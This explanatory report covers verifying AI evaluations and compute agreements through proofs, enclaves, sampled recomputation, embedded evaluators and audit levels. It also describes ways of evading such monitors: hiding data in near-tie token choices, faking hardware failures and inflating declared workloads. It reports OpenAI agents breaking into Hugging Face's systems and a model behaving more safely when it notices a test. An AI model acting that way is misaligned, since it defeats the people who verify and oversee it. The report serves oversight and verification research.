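In principle, a developer could run the model under homomorphic encryption and produce a zero-knowledge proof that it did so correctly. That would hide both secrets and identify the model without any trusted chip. But the proof would have to cover the encrypted computation, which is already thousands of times slower than normal inference.

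It would be more practical to combine the two methods by making the proof inside an enclave. The enclave would hide the questions from the developer, so their privacy would still depend on the hardware, but the proof would show that the score was correct even if somebody had stolen the chip's signing key. FlashProve's prover fits on one 80-gigabyte H100 with about 290 gigabytes of ordinary memory, and the Gemini pilot used the same kind of GPU.

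### What a valid proof leaves open

A proved score shows that the developer has weights that produce the scored answers. South and colleagues point out that this may be enough for a claim in a scientific paper, but customers cannot tell from it whether the developer serves them the same model.

To cover the public service, the developer has to prove some of its everyday answers against the same commitment. South and colleagues suggest that customers could challenge the developer to prove answers chosen at random or because they look suspicious. If a developer secretly used a cheaper model for 10% of requests, a customer who challenged 20 random answers would have about an 88% chance of catching at least one substitution (1 − 0.9²⁰). A failed challenge is convincing only if an honest developer would always pass. A developer that serves a floating-point model but proves a whole-number version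 would often fail, even if it was honest.

Failing to produce a proof can also leak information. Song shows that when rounding sometimes causes these failures, their pattern depends on the model's hidden calculations, and an attacker who sends enough requests can learn from it. The time taken to make a proof might also reveal something about the weights, a risk that FlashProve leaves for later work.

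As with an attested score, the developer could test many versions of a model and publish only the best result. An evaluator can prevent this by requiring the developer to register one commitment before the test and to report the result whatever it is.

Finally, someone has to check the software that checks the proofs. FlashProve uses Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, to prove that its protocol accepts only true statements and hides the weights. It supplies a slow verifier in Lean and a fast one in C++, and the two agreed on every test proof. But FlashProve does not guarantee that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code match exactly, and people still have to read the Lean statements to confirm that they describe the right guarantee. An evaluator that relies on such a proof has to trust whoever checked those statements instead of a chip manufacturer.

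## Checking declared AI use between rival companies or states

A cryptographic proof covers one computation, but an agreement between rivals would have to cover nearly everything their chips do. Suppose two governments agree that neither country will widely release a very capable AI model until it has passed certain safety tests. Each declares what its data centres are running, and the other has to check the declaration without seeing model weights, training methods or users' conversations. Two competing companies could make the same agreement.

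Such agreements are still proposals, but they now have support inside the industry. According to IFP, a US think tank, over 1,300 people who work at the leading AI developers asked Washington in July 2026 to prepare ways of controlling the speed of automated AI research together with other countries. IFP recommends that the US use its AI dialogue with China to prepare ways of verifying compliance.

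### Four things to check and six kinds of evidence

The most detailed plan comes from Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They call the party that declares its computing the prover, and the party that checks it the verifier. Their plan covers only large-scale use, meaning work that occupies thousands of high-end AI chips for several months. The verifier has to establish four things:

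- The prover really did the training or inference it declared.
- The declared models, data and code follow the agreed rules.
- The prover's known data centres did no other large-scale work.
- The prover has no hidden data centres.

A prover that wants to cheat will try to evade the weakest check. If the verifier has a 95% chance of spotting a false declaration but only a 10% chance of finding a hidden data centre, a rational prover will cheat by building a hidden data centre.

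Baker and colleagues propose six layers of evidence, each of which could in principle cover all four points.

| Layer | What the verifier relies on | The authors' assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips that record and sign what they run | Unsolved technical problems and severe security problems |
| Network taps | Devices that intercept data moving between chips | Could fit existing chips, but the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
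| Analogue sensors | Power use and similar measurements, plus recomputation of declared work | Could fit existing chips, but technical problems remain |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff who report violations | Ready to implement, but of unclear effectiveness |
| Interviews | Staff who give themselves away under questioning | Simple and with precedents, but some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Spying, including on communications and computers | Possible without the other side's help, but hard for third parties to check |

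The three layers that depend on people could start soonest. The researchers found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, but they expect that a determined state could get around the three technical layers until research makes substantial progress.

### Commit, sample and recompute

To check that a declaration is true, the verifier can recompute a small part of the declared work. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, describe a version of this procedure for a data centre that answers customers' requests:

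1. Devices on the cables between the data centre and the outside world hash everything that enters or leaves. The verifier receives the hashes, and the prover keeps the data.
2. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random.
3. The prover sends the matching data to a closed facility, which hashes it again to confirm that nobody has changed it.
4. The facility runs the declared model on the recorded input and compares the result with the recorded output.
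5. Only a pass or a fail leaves the facility.

The prover must commit to its records before it learns which ones the verifier will check, so it can't alter only those. Each pass-or-fail result reveals at most one bit about the prover's secrets, so 300 results reveal at most 300 bits.

Rechecking an answer takes less computation than generating it. A model writes its answer one token at a time, but the facility already has the whole answer and can process it in a single pass. *VeriLLM* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2025) reports that checking takes about 1% of the computation needed for inference, while *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that processing a finished text is often three to five times as fast as generating it. Either figure is practical if the verifier rechecks only a few hundred requests out of millions.

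A few hundred random checks can be enough to catch false declarations. If 1% of the declared requests are false, each check has a 99% chance of missing them. The chance that 300 checks all miss is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the verifier has about a 95% chance of catching at least one. The total number of requests hardly matters, so 300 checks work about as well for a billion requests as for a million.

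The smaller the share of false requests, the more checks the verifier needs. For the same 95% chance of detection, it needs about 3,000 checks if 0.1% of the requests are false and about 30,000 if 0.01% are. Out of a billion requests, 0.01% is 100,000, and a prover that falsified that many would have a 97% chance of passing 300 checks undetected.

The calculation also assumes that an honest record always passes. If the comparison wrongly failed 1% of honest records, 300 checks on an honest prover would produce at least one failure 95% of the time, just as if it had falsified 1% of its records. The verifier would then have to count failures. In 3,000 checks, an honest prover would average 30 failures, while one that also falsified 1% of its records would average about 60. The verifier would rarely mistake one for the other, but it would need ten times as many checks.

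### Why an honest rerun can give a different answer

Such false alarms are a real risk because a computer can get different results from the same calculation. Chips round every intermediate result, so the order of the additions can change the total. On a machine that keeps three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If the machine adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

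The order varies with the hardware, the software and the server's load. The effect is usually tiny, but if two words are almost equally likely, it can change which one the model picks, and everything after that word may differ. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a large Qwen model produced 80 different answers when given the same prompt 1,000 times with random sampling switched off.

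An ordinary hash doesn't work for comparing such results, because a difference in the last digit changes the hash completely. The verifier needs a fingerprint that changes only slightly when the computation changes slightly, and a limit on how much change to accept.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) builds such a fingerprint from activations, the numbers a model calculates between its input and its output. Rounding distorts large activations less than small ones, so the method keeps only the 128 largest in the model's final layer, once every 32 tokens. It stores them as the coefficients of a polynomial, which takes 258 bytes instead of the 262 kilobytes needed for all the layer's activations.

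A computer stores each such number as an exponent, which gives its rough size, and a mantissa, which gives its digits. TOPLOC accepts a rerun if no more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ and the mantissas are close enough where the exponents match. When the researchers reran unaltered computations on different GPUs and with different software, at most 28 exponents differed. Secretly adding a system prompt, such as an instruction to always praise tacos, changed at least 67, and using another model changed at least 125.

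The method raised no false alarms and missed no changes in these tests. However, the researchers chose the limits after looking at error statistics from the same tests, so this result is weaker evidence than it would be on fresh data. The wide gap between 28 and 67 is more reassuring. The researchers expect small prompt changes and light fine-tuning to be much harder to detect, and they found only a small margin between 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic.

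TOPLOC has already seen some practical use. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a project that trained a model with help from computers whose owners the organisers had no reason to trust. Validators used TOPLOC to check the text these computers generated, rewarding valid batches and penalising invalid ones.

But matching activations show only that the declared model could have processed the text. A prover could write the answer by hand or with a cheaper model, then feed it through the declared model and record genuine activations.

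DiFR closes most of this gap by checking how the model chose each token. To vary the text, many serving programs add random noise to the score of every possible next token and pick the highest total. The noise comes from a starting number called a seed. If both sides use the same seed, they add the same noise, so their choices should differ only because of rounding.

For each token, the verifier measures how far the total score of the prover's token falls below that of the token the verifier would have chosen. If the verifier's token has a total of 8.31 and the prover's has 8.29, rounding could easily explain the gap of 0.02, but a gap of 3 would be suspicious. The verifier averages these gaps over many tokens and compares the result with averages from runs it knows to be honest.

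Karvonen and colleagues tested detection on three models of 8 to 30 billion weights, with the false-alarm rate held to 1%. In honest runs, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. They could tell almost perfectly within 300 tokens when a provider had compressed the weights to 4 bits. Detecting when it had compressed the model's working memory to 8 bits was harder and typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

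With the largest model, when the honest runs came from a mix of GPU types, the standard score could not reliably detect a small increase in temperature, the setting that controls how random the text is. The score could reliably detect the increase when both sides used the same hardware and software. A verifier should therefore insist on knowing the prover's exact hardware and software.

The number of tokens also affects the sampling calculation. A provider that compresses its model leaves traces in every answer, so the verifier can combine many answers to detect the pattern. If only one request in 100 is false, the verifier has to judge each request separately, and a short answer may not contain enough tokens to reveal a subtle change.

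Both methods require the model's weights. The closed facility would have them, so the methods could work there even on a secret model.

### Computation that nobody declared

A random sample can only include work that the prover recorded. If the prover trains a model at night and leaves the training out of its records, every check of its customers' requests will still pass, whether the verifier makes 300 or 300,000.

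The devices that Cankaya and colleagues propose make secret work less useful, because its results have to leave through a monitored cable. They do not stop the work, and the prover might still smuggle results out inside ordinary answers. A rerun has to tolerate small rounding differences, so the prover can choose between words with nearly equal probability and use the choices as a code. The researchers estimate that this hides about 0.1 bits per token. With 200,000 GPUs each producing 2,000 tokens a second, that would be 40 million bits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

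That is the worst case, in which the prover controls every answer and the cluster never stops. Software that gives the same result every time would close most of the gap, and the researchers report that the Chinese developer DeepSeek has published such software for a large commercial model. A prover could also fake a hardware failure partway through an answer and use the stopping point as a signal. At normal failure rates, this carries only about 1,000 bits a day, which is far too slow to smuggle out a model, but a single bit is enough to reveal whether a secret experiment worked.

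To find undeclared work in a known data centre, Baker and colleagues suggest comparing the computing that the declared work needs with the computing the chips appear to have done. If the declared work should keep the chips busy 70% of the time, but they appear from their power use to be busy 95% of the time, the prover has to explain the difference. A prover might hide undeclared work by exaggerating how much computing its declared work needs, so the verifier also has to look for programs that run suspiciously slowly. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) takes a similar approach, using the electric current that a GPU draws.

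The plan's main weakness is its imprecision. If the verifier can account for the use of 100,000 chips to within 5%, the prover can hide the work of 5,000 chips in the margin of error. That is already large-scale computing by the plan's definition, and larger data centres could hide more. Network taps between the chips could measure their use more exactly, but only if the chips send their data unencrypted or the prover shares the keys.

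Sensors in known data centres can't find a hidden one. To find hidden ones, Baker and colleagues propose tracking random samples of AI chips from manufacture to destruction, checking each chip's location and owner. They admit that chips already sold would be a problem. Satellite images might reveal an ordinary data centre, but not necessarily one that is underground or looks like another kind of building.

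People working on an AI project may notice violations that instruments miss. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254, any of whom might have reported a violation. But a state could restrict a secret project to a few loyal people and watch them closely. That will become easier as AI does more of the engineering, although people still have to build and maintain the data centre.

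### Who could build a machine that both sides trust

Neither side would want the other to build the closed facility alone, because it would hold the prover's most valuable secrets and its verdict could start an international crisis.

Rival states are the hardest case for enclaves in the prover's own chips, because the prover has physical access to the machines and may also control the factory. One expert told Baker and colleagues that security researchers had broken every hardware security module they had got hold of, even though these devices are designed only to protect secrets. Faults in a chip's design usually can't be repaired after manufacture, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100 GPUs would cost $120 billion.

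*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also concludes that enclaves on AI chips need more research before they can support this kind of governance, mainly because they could not cover many GPUs at once. NVIDIA's newer systems have raised the limit to eight GPUs, with an increase to 72 under way, but the largest training runs use many thousands.

Baker and colleagues also describe using a separate, much smaller cluster that each side guards against the other. The verifier supplies, secures and operates the computers, so it can trust the result. The prover controls the room around them. It searches people as they leave, blocks radio signals and makes sure only the agreed information gets out.

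Other designs try to avoid any chip that both sides must trust. Cankaya and colleagues use passive optical splitters, pieces of glass that send part of the light down a second fibre. The verifier's device computes the hashes, and a splitter gives the prover a copy of everything sent to the verifier. The prover can therefore confirm that only hashes are leaving, without trusting the verifier's device.

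Their device also has to replace certain random numbers in internet traffic, because either side could use them to send hidden messages. The two sides choose the replacements with a digital coin flip. Each picks a number and publishes a commitment to it, then both reveal their numbers, and the device combines the two. If either side chose at random, the other can't control the result.

For the most exact comparison, the verifier must recompute on the same type of chip that the prover used, but may suspect that the prover's chips contain a back door. The verifier could give such a chip the recorded inputs but not the recorded outputs, and control every cable leading to it. The chip would then have no outputs to copy and could pass only by calculating the right answer. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* applies a similar separation to the whole facility.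 Fast, complicated hardware does the recomputing, while small, simple devices, which are easier to inspect, handle the hashing and comparing and control what may leave. Zero-knowledge proofs could replace the recomputation if they become practical enough.

### An auditor in a box

Recomputation can show that a declared model produced a declared answer, but checking compliance with many rules requires judgement. For example, if a company promised a competitor not to train on a certain kind of data, somebody would have to read the data to check.

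A proposal called an "auditor in a box" would have an openly published language model do the checking inside an enclave. The two sides first sign a plan that lists the inputs, the instructions to the model and the permitted outputs. They then send in their private data, and ordinary code limits the output, perhaps to a single yes or no. In one demonstration, a company can learn only what share of a user's conversations concern work.

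The auditing model might make mistakes, so a party that thinks it has been wrongly flagged can appeal by submitting evidence to the same box, without showing it to the other side. Deliberate deception is harder to handle, because anyone can download the model and test text on it until they find some that reliably fools it. One suggested defence is to approve several models and choose one at random at the last moment, so that the text would have to fool all of them.

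The working prototype runs in one of Tinfoil's enclaves and is not yet secure, since anyone can log in as either party. Even a finished version would require both parties to trust the enclave, which two companies might do but two hostile governments probably would not. It would also be limited to the questions in the plan and the data it receives, so a company could hide forbidden data by keeping it on another machine.

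### The sceptics' case

Successful arms control has often relied on things inspectors could measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) gives the example of two missiles, the SS-20 and SS-25, that looked identical. A treaty banned only the SS-20, and inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads. The paper argues that AI has no comparable method for detecting harm in advance.

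Recomputation partly answers this objection, because it gives inspectors an objective way to confirm which model ran. Like attestation, it cannot show whether the model is dangerous, so inspectors would still need safety tests.

Another objection is that the limits will not last. As chips and algorithms improve, a violation will need fewer chips and become easier to hide. Baker and colleagues agree that verification probably can't prevent a given capability from spreading indefinitely. They would use it to monitor the most advanced systems so that other countries have time to prepare defences, which is a worthwhile aim but much more modest than a permanent ban.

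The equipment is also largely untested. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration of their device in a few months, but they have not yet tested the complete design. Their software simulation handled about 39 million bits a second, whereas a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion. Other researchers have built hardware that rewrites traffic at that speed, so the gap is probably an engineering problem rather than a fundamental one.

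The political objection may be the hardest to answer. In May 2025, US Vice President JD Vance said he did not know whether the US could pause dangerous AI development, because China might carry on. Supporters of verification could reply that it is meant to remove this doubt, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) notes that whether an agreement is politically feasible can depend on whether states can check it. But a good verification method would not make either government want an agreement or let foreign inspectors into its data centres. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce such agreements, deliberately excludes legal, commercial and sovereignty problems.

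Rival companies might be able to start sooner than states, because they often use the same chip suppliers and can write court-enforceable penalties for false declarations into a contract. They still could not be certain that a declaration was true. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies and judge that the top two are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. Only the highest level would rule out serious deception by the company.

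## Sealed tests compared with inspectors inside the company

The main alternative to sealed testing is for the developer to show its secrets to a few people it trusts and restrict what they can repeat. Most of the audits that Brundage and colleagues describe depend on such people reading the company's documents, questioning its staff and examining its systems.

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to allow inspectors inside the company, whom the industry calls embedded evaluators. Pressure to do so had been growing since July, when OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models.

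### Six people at Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff have company computers, office space and access to roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's employees can talk to them as they would to colleagues, but customer data, legally privileged information and the models' architecture are off limits.

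Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports on its risks, incidents and safety practices, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories set in advance. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the cuts were justified, provided it doesn't reveal what they covered.

Anthropic plans three tiers of access for evaluators, and only METR is in the highest. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier will see more and be able to publish without approval, subject to redactions.

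Anthropic compares the scheme to the resident examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. But banks can't choose their examiners, whereas Anthropic chose METR. Anthropic is also paying another evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, although it says pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*).

### Four agreements at OpenAI

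OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-like access in September. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, names four assessors: METR and the research organisations Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. The other terms vary, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and the assessors' own announcements.

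| Assessor | What it examines | What it can see | Particular limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour | OpenAI chooses which staff it can interview |
| Goodfire | Models' internal calculations during training | "Deep access" to models and systems | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |
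| METR | Alignment (whether models do what their developer intends) and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Whatever access the two sides agree | Narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests catch problems such as deception | A handful of models, their raw reasoning, selected tests and safety documents | It cannot publish results on models used only inside OpenAI |

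Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. Under a condition quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can publish what OpenAI staff tell its people only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. "Attestation" here means the company's word, with no chip involved. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report that it declined.

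Transluce's agreement is the most openly documented. The nonprofit says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its six weeks of access are "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves each team member and decides on requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment. Its unredacted findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody outside the company's management will read the parts redacted for the public.

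Critics say this falls short of Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, points out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) also objects that OpenAI can set different terms for each assessor.

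Sealed testing has one clear advantage over all these agreements, which is that the two sides decide what may leave an enclave before anyone knows the result, whereas a developer redacts a report after reading it. Anthropic's fixed categories and Apollo's rule that OpenAI can't request a cut merely because a finding is unfavourable reduce the risk that a developer will remove findings it dislikes, but people still have to interpret them.

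### A public body that keeps the questions

The US standards institute NIST offers a third option with its AI Technology Evaluation, a testing service it opened in July. According to the programme's road map (NIST, 2026), data providers send a private dataset and a task to perform on it, and model providers send models. NIST runs the tests as a neutral third party and publishes the scores with measures of uncertainty.

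NIST posts results for all submitted systems and names the organisations that submitted them, so a developer can't submit ten versions of a model and reveal only the best score. Neither an attested score nor a cryptographic proof prevents this selective reporting by itself.

The drawback is that NIST holds both sides' secrets. According to NIST's *FAQs*, it will protect data and models as "controlled unclassified information", a US government category for sensitive material that is not classified. The category is a set of handling rules, so the protection depends on NIST's staff and computers. The road map still lists enough security for such data among the aims for the finished programme.

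The programme is also small. It opened with three tests and results from one model, and will add very few tests or models in its first phase. None of the three covers dangerous abilities. NIST warns against expecting similar performance on new tasks.

### Is mutual privacy necessary?

Bucknall and colleagues argue that evaluation can't be effective unless it protects both sides' secrets. Their argument has five steps:

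1. Evaluators need information that developers want to keep private, such as training details, internal calculations and versions of the model without safeguards.
2. Developers have good reasons to withhold it, and want assurance that evaluators will behave properly.
3. Evaluators have secrets too, because a developer that knows the questions or scoring method can raise its score without improving the model.
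4. Developers can get their assurance by watching evaluators work, but this exposes the evaluators' secrets.
5. Unless an arrangement meets both sides' needs, either the evaluator knows too little or nobody can rely on the test.

The 2026 agreements support the first step. Apollo can't judge whether training rewarded bad behaviour without looking at the training. Bucknall and colleagues give the simpler example of GPT-4 drawing an impressive-looking unicorn by writing code in TikZ, a language for diagrams. The internet already held a collection of animals drawn in TikZ, so only someone who can search the training data can tell how much the model copied.

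The second step is right about developers' motives. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* carries a Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI feared evaluators would take secrets to rivals. But Anthropic gave METR wide access and relied on contracts, company computers and redactions to protect its secrets. Developers can evidently share a great deal with six people without cryptography, though they might need it to share as much with 600.

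Whether the third step holds depends on the kind of evaluation. A developer that reads 1,000 test questions can train its next model on them. Knowing that METR is studying last spring's training run doesn't let the developer change that run, although it could withhold or delete records. Secrecy therefore matters most before the evidence exists. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* describes an earlier review of an Anthropic risk report, in which METR asked the company more than two dozen questions and necessarily revealed what it wanted to know.

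Embedded evaluators also know who has talked to them, a secret that Bucknall and colleagues leave off their list. An employee who thinks a manager ignored a warning may speak only in confidence. METR proposed private staff interviews the day before Anthropic's announcement. Apollo's rule makes such confidences harder to keep, because asking OpenAI to confirm a remark could reveal who made it.

The fourth step fits what happened next quite well. According to the Reuters report, one measure under discussion was having company employees observe the embedded teams. Even without an observer, OpenAI could in principle monitor the devices it supplies, which Transluce will use for its work.

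The conclusion is therefore too strong as a general rule. A test needs mutual privacy if its questions have to stay useful, but METR can learn a lot from records and interviews even when Anthropic knows what METR is looking for. Privacy also wouldn't fix the weak bargaining position of evaluators that Bucknall and colleagues describe, in which a developer that dislikes an evaluator's terms can walk away. Nor would an enclave have settled the dispute over publication. Reuters' sources said that both companies were still seeking strict control over publication on 5 October, though Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions.

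### What each method can find

| Method | What it can find | What it may miss | Could it run in an enclave now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed question set | Known kinds of failure, and differences between models | Rare failures and anything its authors didn't think of | Yes, if the model fits |
| Open-ended red-teaming | Unexpected failures and ways around safeguards | Failures the testers lack the time or skill to provoke | Yes in principle, with a limit on prompts |
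| Inspection of activations | Signs of processing that the model's answers don't reveal | Patterns nobody yet knows how to recognise | Fixed checks could, but exploration is difficult |
| Review of records and conduct | Bad incentives in training, ignored warnings and broken commitments | Whatever the company hides or never wrote down | Only small parts |

A fixed test can easily miss rare failures. If a model gives a dangerous answer to one request in 10,000, it has about a 90% chance of answering 1,000 questions without giving one (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰). Even a perfect result can't rule out a failure rate of 0.3%, because a model that fails that often would still pass all 1,000 questions about 5% of the time. At a million requests a day, that rate means 3,000 failures daily. These figures assume that the test questions resemble real use.

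The model may also notice that it is taking a test. The Greek outlet LiFO reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, showed signs of this in about 13% of Anthropic's automated scenarios. Models tend to follow their rules more strictly when they notice a test, so the results can make them look safer than they are. An enclave doesn't prevent this, because it hides the questions from the developer, but the model still has to read them.

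In red-teaming, people try to make a model misbehave, choosing each prompt based on the last answer. If the model refuses to explain how to make a poison, the tester might pose as a chemistry teacher or split the request into harmless-looking parts. Testers could do this through an encrypted connection to an enclave, much like a private chat service, but the developer would lose its usual way of checking that they stay within agreed limits. The developer could have the enclave cap the number of prompts, but a cap would not reveal what the testers did with the answers.

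A model's activations (its internal numbers) can contain information that never appears in its answers. A hypothetical model with 100 layers, each producing 10,000 two-byte numbers, would generate 2 megabytes of activations per token, or 2 gigabytes for a 1,000-token answer. A small program trained to recognise one pattern could read all of this inside an enclave and release only a yes or no. A researcher who doesn't yet know what to look for would want to browse the activations, but disclosing enough of them might help someone reconstruct the model. That is a reason to do exploratory research on the developer's premises, as Goodfire plans to.

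Reviewing a company's conduct depends most on human judgement. For its review of a 2025 pilot risk report, METR read unredacted internal documents, received written answers and interviewed key employees. In the later review it also saw five passages missing from the public version of the report.

Apollo's assignment shows how little of such work can be done in an enclave. It will assess four claims: (1) training did not encourage models to subvert their developer's intentions, (2) strong tests don't provoke subversion, (3) models haven't attempted it during internal use, and (4) OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. A sealed test could help with the second claim, but the first depends on training records, the third on logs of what OpenAI's agents have done, and the fourth on a close look at the company's monitoring.

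An AI model inside the enclave could perhaps read the records and release only its conclusions, but those conclusions may be unreliable. In the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, two METR staff and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher from another nonprofit, had six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones quotes Greenblatt as saying that the agents' findings were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Newer agents may do better, but someone who receives only a verdict from an enclave can't check it against the original records, as these investigators could, and may not know if the company left out a file.

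### Where sealed tests fit in an audit

Brundage and colleagues define their four AI Assurance Levels by how confident an auditor can be in the conclusions. The costs are rough estimates, and the dates are forecasts from January 2026.

| Level | Time and access | Cost | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks or a few months; API access to several versions and some internal information | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
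| 2, moderate | Months; some model internals, safety documents, samples of logs and staff interviews | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3, high | Several years; full access to models and authority to examine any decision | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Continuous checks by several teams, including surprise inspections | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

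At level 1, auditors take most of the company's statements on trust and can't detect deliberate concealment. At level 2, they rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves, for example by repeating some of the company's tests. A level 3 audit should expose most concealment, and a level 4 audit should remain reliable even if the company uses every opportunity to cheat.

Brundage and colleagues recommend secure test environments whenever an audit involves sensitive material, and want them to stop the company from observing or influencing the tests. Confidential evaluation has no level of its own, and the related tools are spread across several. Private question sets belong to level 1. Level 2 adds statistical checks that the audited model is the one customers use, and level 3 adds cryptographic records of training. Level 4 adds hardware attestation, and auditors would also take sample chips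 apart to look for tampering.

The Gemini pilot, as its participants describe it, would not reach level 1 by itself, because that level includes reviewing documents and interviewing key staff. METR's work at Anthropic looks closest to level 2. METR has broad access to people and systems, but level 3 would require full access to the models, and Anthropic does not give access to their architecture. Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI fall somewhere between levels 1 and 2.

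People from AVERI, METR, Apollo and Transluce helped write the paper, and all four organizations would benefit from a larger market for audits. The case for looking beyond the model is still sound, because even a perfect test of a public model gives no information about a more capable one that the company uses only internally.

### A substitute for access, or a way to widen it

A developer could reasonably prefer sealed tests to embedded evaluators. With sealed tests, no evaluator reads its plans or takes its secrets to a rival, and the developer doesn't have to negotiate over each paragraph of a report. If the only claim to check is that a model refuses requests for help with weapons, a good sealed test might be all the evidence outsiders need.

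The danger is that developers will offer the score in place of everything else. A sealed test is less embarrassing for them than an inspector who asks why a safety team's warning went unanswered. Brundage and colleagues worry more generally that auditing could become a checkbox exercise, and recommend that auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason. That seems right when an auditor asks for training logs and the developer offers an enclave instead.

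On the more hopeful view, sealed tests would mostly help evaluators who have no inside access for the tests to replace. Few university groups or foreign testing institutes will ever work inside Anthropic or OpenAI. The companies have also discussed barring people embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. With sealed tests, an outside group could run the same 1,000 questions in enclaves at five developers and compare the results without having staff at any of them.

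Readers would still have to judge whether the secret questions were any good. Bucknall and colleagues suggest accrediting evaluators and keeping tests secret only where the subject requires it. An accreditor could read the 1,000 questions on the public's behalf, as long as it could keep them secret too.

The two approaches can also cover some of each other's gaps. An embedded evaluator could confirm that the weights in an enclave are the ones customers use, which AVERI had no published way to do in the Gemini pilot. The evaluator could also use an enclave to test a suspicion raised by a training log without showing the developer the questions. Combining the approaches would need few new inventions, but the developer would have to accept both the inspector and the sealed test. A law that counted either one as a full audit would give developers a reason to choose whichever was less likely to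 find something.
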